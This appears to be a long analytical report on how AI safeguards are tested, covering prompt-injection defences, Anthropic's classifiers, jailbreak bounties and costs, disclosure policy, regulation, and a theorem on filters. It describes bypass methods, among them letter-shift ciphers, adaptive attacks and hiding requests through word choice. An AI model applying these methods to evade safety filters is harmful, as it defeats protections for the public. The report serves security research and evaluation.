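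These results depend on whether one counts the share of submissions that succeed or whether any attacker succeeds at all. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of the participants' submissions worked, compared with 11.1% without it. MELON made the attackers work harder, but at least one still succeeded, and an attacker who wants to steal a file needs to succeed only once. Rates per submission are also noisy, because people vary in skill and effort. For several defences, the rates were higher than with no defence.

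The attackers arguably had unrealistic help. The search had access to each detector's confidence score, which a real service would normally hide, and the researchers set no realistic limit on computing. The human participants had neither advantage, and nobody told them which defence they faced. However, they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, which is more than most outsiders can see.

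The study also provides little evidence about the strongest classifiers, because three of its four filters were small. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that some larger deployed systems held up in outside tests that year. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### When designers run the adaptive attack themselves

Shi and colleagues claim that PromptArmor resists adaptive attacks. They ran an automated tool against the protected agent, and the tool's five best attacks succeeded in only 0.34% of cases. Nasr and colleagues cite this work among papers that typically apply generic attacks instead of designing one for the defence. The disagreement is unresolved because Nasr and colleagues did not attack PromptArmor themselves.

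PromptArmor's results give some reason to doubt the 0.34% as a measure of the defence. The five attacks tuned against the protected agent succeeded in 37% of cases without the defence, whereas five tuned on an unprotected agent had succeeded in 70%. The tool may have had too few successes to learn from and so produced weaker attacks in general. If so, the weakness of the attacks explains the 0.34% as much as the defence does.

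Later designers have given the attacker more help. In *AttriGuard* (2026), the adaptive attacker receives a description of the defence, learns which actions it blocked and has 200 tries at each case.

Even a good adaptive test shows only how well a system resists the amount of effort the attacker makes. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but 66% at the largest budget. The researchers also had trouble comparing their results with earlier ones, because few earlier teams had released attack programs that others could run. On one set of 80 scenarios, an existing attack succeeded in two, while the researchers' own attack succeeded in six with only 25 queries, so a designer who had used the older attack would have reported a better score for the same system.

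Other designers have moved the protection outside the model. In some of these systems, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so a planted instruction can't add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left such systems out of their tests because their attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these designs suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) objects that designers have judged defences outside the model on fixed benchmarks too, and that these defences have not been tested against the kind of attack that broke the twelve defences.

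### A check in ordinary code

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested one simple protection of this kind. They put three secrets, including a database access code, in the hidden instructions of a Gemini 2.5 Pro chatbot with its built-in safety filters switched off. An automated attacker tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round and using the replies to plan the next round. They compared nine configurations, from no defence to several defences combined, in more than 20,000 attacks.

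After 25 rounds, most defences had leaked only a little, and a designer who stopped there could have reported good results. Within 500 rounds, every defence that relied on the model's obedience leaked almost completely when used alone. The first of these failed in round 49 and the last in round 277. A filter on incoming messages failed in round 39. The attacker typically made almost no progress for a long time and then succeeded suddenly, so its early failures gave little warning.

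The only protection that held was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. The code applies this rule however an attack is worded. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that used it, though the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers detected leaks by searching replies for the secrets, the chatbot's name and runs of words from the instructions. The filter searched for much the same text, so it blocked nearly everything that could have counted as a leak. Both would have missed a reply that gave away a secret in altered form, as the researchers acknowledge. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

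The check works for exact copies because the developer knows the secrets in advance and can list them. Nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon, so a safety classifier has to classify text by its meaning and can make mistakes.

The study also offers some support for combining defences. When the researchers removed the output check from the full combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored too low to contain a complete secret. Nasr and colleagues are more pessimistic about combining defences because their attacks got past several filters at once. The studies used different attackers and goals, so both findings could be right.

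### Prompt lists and cipher tests compared

Designers of image ciphers and of language-model defences both relied on tests they could run without an attacker. The table compares those tests with an adaptive attack.

| Test | What it measures | Who chooses the material | Can a designer tune to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram, entropy and correlation | Whether one cipher-image looks like noise | The designer picks the pictures and keys | Yes, by adding a scrambling step that anyone can undo |
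| NPCR and UACI | How much two images differ | The designer picks the pair | Yes, with changes that spread widely but predictably |
| Catch rate on held-out examples | Whether a classifier recognises harmful requests like those already collected | Usually the developer | Yes, by collecting more of the same kind |
| List of known jailbreaks | Whether old attacks still work | Outsiders write the attacks, and the developer often picks the list | Yes, by training on the list |
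| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | Whether the system is too cautious | Often outsiders | Yes, by training on similar prompts |
| Adaptive attack | What a particular attacker can achieve with a given effort | The attacker | Only to attacks the designer can foresee |

Unlike cipher tests such as histograms, the prompt lists contain actual attacks and can help developers estimate how a model handles everyday misuse. For that estimate, developers can collect requests from real users, as Arena did from 180,000 conversations.

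When outsiders publish the attacks, a designer has a harder time picking flattering material but still has some choice. GPT-5 Mini shows how much the underlying model matters, and the form of the test matters too. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that the same commercial models ranked in a different order on single prompts than in longer conversations.

The two kinds of test are most alike in that a weak defence can be tuned to pass them. Stanek's deliberately weak cipher matched the scores of a published one while revealing three quarters of the picture. A language-model equivalent would be a filter that stores a list of known jailbreaks and blocks only exact copies. It would score perfectly on the list and never block a harmless request, but changing one word of a jailbreak would defeat it. Testing on held-out examples would expose this filter, but not one that had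 learned the general style of published attacks. Nasr and colleagues observe that a defence that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easiest to break once someone tries new attacks.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. But the prompts are still fixed, whereas *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker can learn where a defence fails by reading the replies.

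Fixed sets also become less informative as models improve. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, removed a safety set called WildGuardTest from one of its indexes because of its "high saturation". Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a separate safety index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether models still refuse harmful requests when users apply common adversarial techniques. The index rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. But developers can train on the public sets, and a single combined score can hide a weak result on the adversarial test. Artificial Analysis calls this version a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated techniques.

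## 2025 to 2026: safety classifiers attacked by outsiders before and after release

Some developers now pay outsiders to break their defences before relying on them, which designers of image ciphers rarely did. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example. Anthropic trains these safety classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules on what to block, called a "constitution". The published versions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

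### How the classifiers work

The first system, which Sharma and others described in 2025, had one classifier that checked the user's prompt and another that checked the model's answer as it appeared. On real traffic, the system refused 0.38% of requests and added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the flaws that later testing exposed and the system that Anthropic built in response.

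The main flaw was that neither classifier checked the prompt and the answer together. Testers could break up a request so the prompt seemed harmless, or have the model disguise its answer so it made sense only alongside the prompt. These tricks also made the model less capable. On hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one trick and to 32% with another. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find tricks that reduced the model's capability less.

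They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer in the context of the prompt. This cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheaper first stage, called a probe, which reads the protected model's activations instead of its text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b),$$

where $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one of Google's open models would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

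The probe is difficult to train because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score an answer before it is finished. If two conversations start identically and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score during the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm scores were highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block.

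If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. But the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe sends it, so an attacker who fools the probe gets past the whole system. To reduce this risk, the designers set the probe's threshold low. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of a million exchanges, the second classifier would check about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500, compared with 3,800 refusals at the 2025 rate.

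The new design does not explain most of this improvement, because the older two-classifier system refused only 0.073% of real traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison.

### What the human testers found

Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get past each version. Testers had to find a single method that drew detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the harmful detail an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues called a method high-risk if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

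| System | Test queries | High-risk methods | Methods that worked on all eight | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and finding the one high-risk method took 30 hours. These attacks provide much better evidence than a static test, and the testers had a financial reason to succeed.

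This result is weaker evidence that the final system is the strongest of the four. If it were only as strong as the version without a probe, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.7 high-risk methods on average, and one or none roughly half the time. Even the oldest system would do that well about 12% of the time. These estimates wrongly treat queries as independent, but one success is still too few to rank the systems.

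The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues first define a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the target questions in a field, and the high-risk method meets that definition. Their claim that nobody found one uses a stricter definition, under which a jailbreak must work on all eight questions.

The third system shows how much the choice of testers matters. Nobody in the reward programme found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside it found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Government testers also found problems that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both attacked several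 early versions of the classifiers and found vulnerabilities before and after release.

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated attack costing a few hundred dollars in queries had succeeded against safety classifiers that had withstood nearly all attempts in thousands of hours of human testing. The classifiers' developers cautioned that such an attack takes considerable skill and that a real attacker would risk account bans.

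These caveats matter for judging the danger, but the result still shows that the number of hours people spent attacking a system is little evidence of how it will withstand attacks they did not try. The signature scheme HAWK likewise survived expert review until an AI model attacked it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's tests for the leading AI companies, Davies reported that the team had broken every frontier model they tried, though the work had become much harder.

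### What a jailbreak costs

Testing hours are hard to compare between companies because each picks its own testers and targets. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of breaking each one.

Timm and colleagues assembled the attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from publicly shared techniques. They generated 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced tester designed 500 more. The team first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five fields. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a field, they tried it on 24 new ones from that field, and then on the full set of 72, where the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied.

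| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The two lower figures are simply FAR.AI's spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But a real attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost to someone who tries attacks one by one and stops at the first success:

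$$\text{cost} = c\,\big[\,8 + s\,(103 - 8)\,\big] \times \frac{N}{W} \times R.$$

Here $c$ is the price of one attempt and $s$ is the average chance that an attack passes a quick check on eight requests. An attack that passes needs 103 attempts in total to confirm it is reliable. $N$ is the number of attacks available, $W$ is the number expected to pass both checks, and $R$ raises the estimate if the successful attacks are near-copies.

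Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and one attack in ten passes the quick check. Each attack then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs 35 cents. If 10 out of 1,000 attacks would pass both checks, the attacker tries about 100 and spends $35, or $70 if $R$ is 2. The $R$ correction is debatable, because an attacker who draws at random from a fixed list finds the first success just as quickly whether or not the successes resemble each other.

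By this method, breaking Grok cost $102–$206 and breaking Gemini cost $307–$581, depending on the field. If the attacker skipped the quick check, the costs rose to $719–$954 for Grok and roughly $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. Grok remained the cheapest to break under every assumption tested, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

The exception was biology, where no random attack was universal against either model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates the result by saying $58 bought an attack that worked in every field.

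The figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower limit. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would need to try more than 330 on average. The limit depends on how many attacks FAR.AI ran, and a model that would cost $20,000 to break would get the same result in this test as one that would cost $20 million. In the field-by-field results, Grok's biology safeguards have the same lower limit, $14,200, as Claude's and GPT's safeguards in every field.

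### What the comparison leaves out

Timm and colleagues used only static attacks. They say adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest defences but cost much more to run. The dollar figures apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people had identified in a sample, so the counts are probably too low. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

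A separate test suggests that leaving out adaptive attacks greatly changes a test's results. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers four kinds of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. The two models blocked nearly all requests hidden by fixed disguises, and most of the remaining failures came from adaptive attacks. Franco (2026) extended the work to Fable 5.1.

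Outsiders have also broken GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that survived FAR.AI's attacks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard with the comparison. It requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop any known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Competitors already use all the defences this requires, so a developer who fails to meet the standard can't claim that the problem is unsolved.

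### A known flaw in a new model

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but that three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested.

One attack used a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on the new model every time, after about 15 minutes of effort. Even a static test using old public jailbreaks would have found this flaw. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the capability loss that Cunningham and colleagues observed is not a dependable protection.

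A company that runs its own model can add a classifier when someone reports a jailbreak. DeepSeek can do that for its own service, but it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for a model like this. In April, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none had found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks.

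UK AISI did find a more limited one. *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, in SC Media, reports that UK AISI's testers needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, they could also get the model to take some harmful actions as an agent, but not to complete long attacks. UK AISI warned that the testing period was short and that these times don't show how robust Fable is compared with other models.

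On 12 June, three days after the release, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

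Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

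Anthropic concluded that the technique gave attackers nothing new, and it explained this by what it calls a safety margin. It had deliberately given Fable's classifiers a low threshold, so they also blocked many requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers and still reach only something Anthropic would have been willing to allow.

Anthropic argued that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, hardly any new frontier model could stay on the market. Cryptographers treated even an impractical attack on Magenta as a serious defect, but they had better ciphers to choose from. Anthropic says that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

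The government's public statements contain far less technical detail. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for its evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked which tests supported the order, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. In July, the head of the bureau responsible for export controls told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to do so (S&P Global, 2026).

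The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, he lifted the controls on both models. In the announcement, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The wording suggests that the risk had changed, but not how.

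Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often, sending them to the older Opus 4.8. The 99% figure covers only a known attack, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier works against attackers who know it was added.

Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the original safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear why the government required a recall or how much the new classifier reduced the risk. The case mainly shows that nobody had agreed beforehand on what kind of jailbreak should stop a release.

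### Grading a jailbreak

After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
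- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an actual attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. But a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would receive a high score. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

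Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same things. This makes some sense, because blocking one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But the score depends on which other models are available, so a jailbreak can be rated less serious just because a competitor releases a poorly protected model. The score also measures the harm from a particular jailbreak, not how easily the same attacker could find a worse one.

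In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own scale for jailbreaks. It grades them on capability gain, scope and ease of use, much as Anthropic's draft does. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scale with CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. A common scale would help companies and governments discuss the same jailbreak, but they would still have to decide which score justifies delaying or withdrawing a model.

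### Reporting a jailbreak

Attacking a commercial AI model is less straightforward than attacking an AES candidate because the attack may break the company's terms of use, and publishing a working jailbreak could help criminals before the company fixes it. Outside researchers therefore need a private way to report what they find.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. To report weapons-related jailbreaks, researchers had to be accepted into a reward programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, they needed permission to discuss even repaired flaws. The companies graded the reports themselves, using criteria that the researchers could not see.

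After the Fable case, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks. It pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Participants can tell other affected companies about the jailbreaks they find, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure, since Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks remained closed.

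Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Google argued that such problems need long-term work. It relied on feedback buttons in its products, which don't let users explain a method. SpaceXAI provided an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

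Both authors have an interest in better access for outside testers, and FAR.AI also tests models for many of the companies it ranks. But their complaint about non-disclosure agreements affects how far a developer's test results can be trusted. If a company can keep successful attacks secret, the public record will overrepresent failed attacks, the opposite of the bias in published work on image ciphers.

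Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected company and allow publication after a limited time. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. FLARE-AI still depends on companies being willing to respond.

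### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, document the tests and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. METR, which evaluates AI models, turned the requirements into a template for company safety policies (METR, 2025). The template includes independent outside assessments, deadlines for reporting incidents and a policy review at least once a year.

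METR says its later version also draws on California's SB 53. This law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but it doesn't require them to use any.

Federal rules are looser. On 2 June 2026, a week before Fable's release, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It required three agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers of such models can give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) notes the arrangement is voluntary.

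The order also disclaims any power to require licences for releasing AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, DW reported. So in practice, the US government can stop a release without having published a standard that a developer could test against.

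The European and Californian rules don't set a pass mark either, and largely leave developers to decide what result would stop a release. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised the leading companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decision.

Developers also still largely decide what access outside testers get. When Fable returned, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. But in September it released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI for testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI could still test the model later, but any flaws it found would be in a system that people were already using.

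## Where a language model differs from a cipher

AI safeguards differ from image ciphers in ways that affect how useful an attack before release would be. The table lists seven differences and how each affects the case for such attacks.

| Cipher | Language model and its safeguards | Effect on the case for attack before release |
|---|---|---|
| Has a key and an exact security goal | Have no key, and "harmful" has no formal definition | Strengthens it |
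| Treats every message alike | Must answer useful requests and refuse harmful ones | Strengthens it |
| Stays the same for decades | Change every few months | Weakens the case for one long trial, strengthens the case for repeated short ones |
| Leaves recorded cipher-images exposed once broken | Developers can patch flaws and ban attackers | Weakens it, except for downloadable models |
| Loses its standing over a slight weakness | Are useful even if they only slow attackers down | Leaves it, but testers should measure cost |
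| Has a tested standard as an alternative | Have no tested standard | Strengthens it |
| Cannot react to a test | The model may recognise a test | Weakens it for tests of the model's own behaviour, mostly leaves it for filters |

### No key and no exact goal

A cipher's designer can easily add security by lengthening the key. Schneier (2026) points out in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that one more bit in the key adds hardly any work for the user but doubles the attacker's. Ten more bits multiply the attacker's work by about a thousand. Safety classifiers have no known equivalent. A developer can make a classifier larger or train it on more examples, but can't calculate how much harder that makes a jailbreak.

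The goal of a cipher is also exact. AES fails if anyone with feasible computing power can tell it apart from a random rearrangement of blocks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser began working on AI to stop models from producing bad information, and ran into the problem of defining "bad". In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she objects to the usual goal of "aligning with human values" because those values "seem to be a moving target".

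Company policies leave the same gap. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities only once the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject them. Two careful people could follow this procedure and disagree about the same jailbreak, much as Anthropic and the US government disagreed about Claude Fable 5.

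Nobody can prove that a safeguard meets its goal unless that goal is exact, so most of the evidence has to come from attacks. The lack of an exact goal strengthens the case for attacking safeguards before release, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Developers can make them easier to interpret by choosing a narrower goal in advance, as Anthropic did when it asked testers to obtain detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Testers can then score each attempt, although the score covers only those eight questions.

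### A theorem about filters

AES encrypts a holiday photograph and a military map in the same way, but a safety filter has to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. Because it must let ordinary requests through, an attacker can get past it by making a harmful request look ordinary.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, turned this weakness into a theorem. They assume the following:

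- The filter checks prompts before they reach the model, cannot see inside the model, and does far less computing than the model does.
- The filter accepts ordinary prompts with high probability. Otherwise it could stop every attack by rejecting everything.
- There are a great many possible ordinary prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working at once.

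Under these assumptions, they proved that there are language models that no such filter can protect. An attacker can easily write prompts that make these models behave harmfully and that the filter cannot distinguish from ordinary prompts. The proof works for any definition of "harmful", so a better definition would not help.

A well-known time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. Its creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$, picks a starting number $r$, and publishes $n$ and $r$. The solution is

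$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which means squaring $r$ over and over, $t$ times, and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The creator can take a shortcut by first finding the remainder of $2^t$ after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

For example, if $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, then $n = 77$. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator knows that $(p-1)(q-1)$ is 60 and that $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so they can compute the solution as $2^4 = 16$ without the ten squarings. In a real puzzle, $n$ has hundreds of digits, and finding $p$ and $q$ from it is impractical.

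The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The attacker must then turn the puzzle and the encrypted request into bits that look random to anyone without time to solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues do this with standard cryptographic methods.

Next, the attacker hides these bits in an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that imitates a user's writing makes random choices, and the attacker uses the disguised bits to make them. For example, if "please" and "kindly" are equally likely at some point, the program could write "please" for a 0 and "kindly" for a 1. A long enough prompt can carry all the bits. When the options are not equally likely, it may be impossible to tell from one word exactly which bits produced it, so the method carries the leftover randomness forward to later words.

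The model in the proof works out which choices produced the prompt, recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. If it finds no hidden request, it answers the prompt as usual. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the hidden bits from real randomness. If the filter accepts 99% of ordinary prompts, it must also accept about 99% of the attacker's.

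### Filters in use

The theorem is that some models defeat every fast filter. The model in the proof has a hidden mode that Ball and colleagues designed for the purpose, and they call its behaviour "stylized". Nobody has shown that Claude or GPT looks for puzzles in its users' choice of words. Quanta Magazine therefore goes too far in writing that the result should hold for any filter-based system, now or in the future.

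Ball and colleagues reply that an outside organisation may have to filter a model it cannot inspect, so its filter should work for every possible model. This is a reasonable demand of a regulator or a company that sells filters. A developer, however, only needs a filter for its own model, which it can inspect. Anthropic's probe reads the protected model's activations, so the theorem does not cover it.

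The proof also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues describe the gap as typically between $t$ steps and $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half, a puzzle that takes a trillion steps to solve would defeat filters limited to a million steps, but the proof would not cover a filter only ten times faster than the model. Their conclusion that spending on safety must match spending on capability is therefore stronger than the theorem.

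Ball and colleagues also proved a result for filters that check the model's answers, including filters that do more computing than the model. But only someone who computes for far longer can detect the harm in this proof. They accept that a filter is easy to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Step-by-step instructions for a weapon, written in plain English, are much easier to recognise as harmful.

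Real attackers don't need time-lock puzzles. Ball and colleagues tried 1,097 known jailbreak prompts on two small public filters. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers shifted each letter along the alphabet and told the model to decode the text, the figures rose to 88% and 92%. Quanta Magazine reports that other researchers used a letter-substitution cipher to get past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The filters failed even though Katz and Lindell's textbook uses this cipher as an example of one that is trivial to break.

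The theorem strengthens the case for attacking safeguards, because it shows that no input filter that uses little compute can be guaranteed to work for every model. But outside testers who could only send prompts would be very unlikely to discover the hidden mode in the proof, since ordinary prompts almost never trigger it. Ball and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors get access to a model's weights.

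In May 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the American standards agency, published a different proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. In a June announcement, NIST summarised the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. But a defence can be useful even if an attack on it exists. Trying every key will always break AES, which is secure because that would take far too long. Vassilev's proof includes no method for finding the prompts, so it doesn't show how much work an attack on a given system would take.

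### Results that expire

AES has not changed since 2001, so 25 years of failed attacks are evidence about the same cipher. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by early November it had reached version 5.2. Developers also adjust their filters between model releases. A test result applies to one version of the model, with one filter set to one threshold. If a developer raises the threshold after the test because customers complain about refusals, people are no longer using the system the testers attacked.

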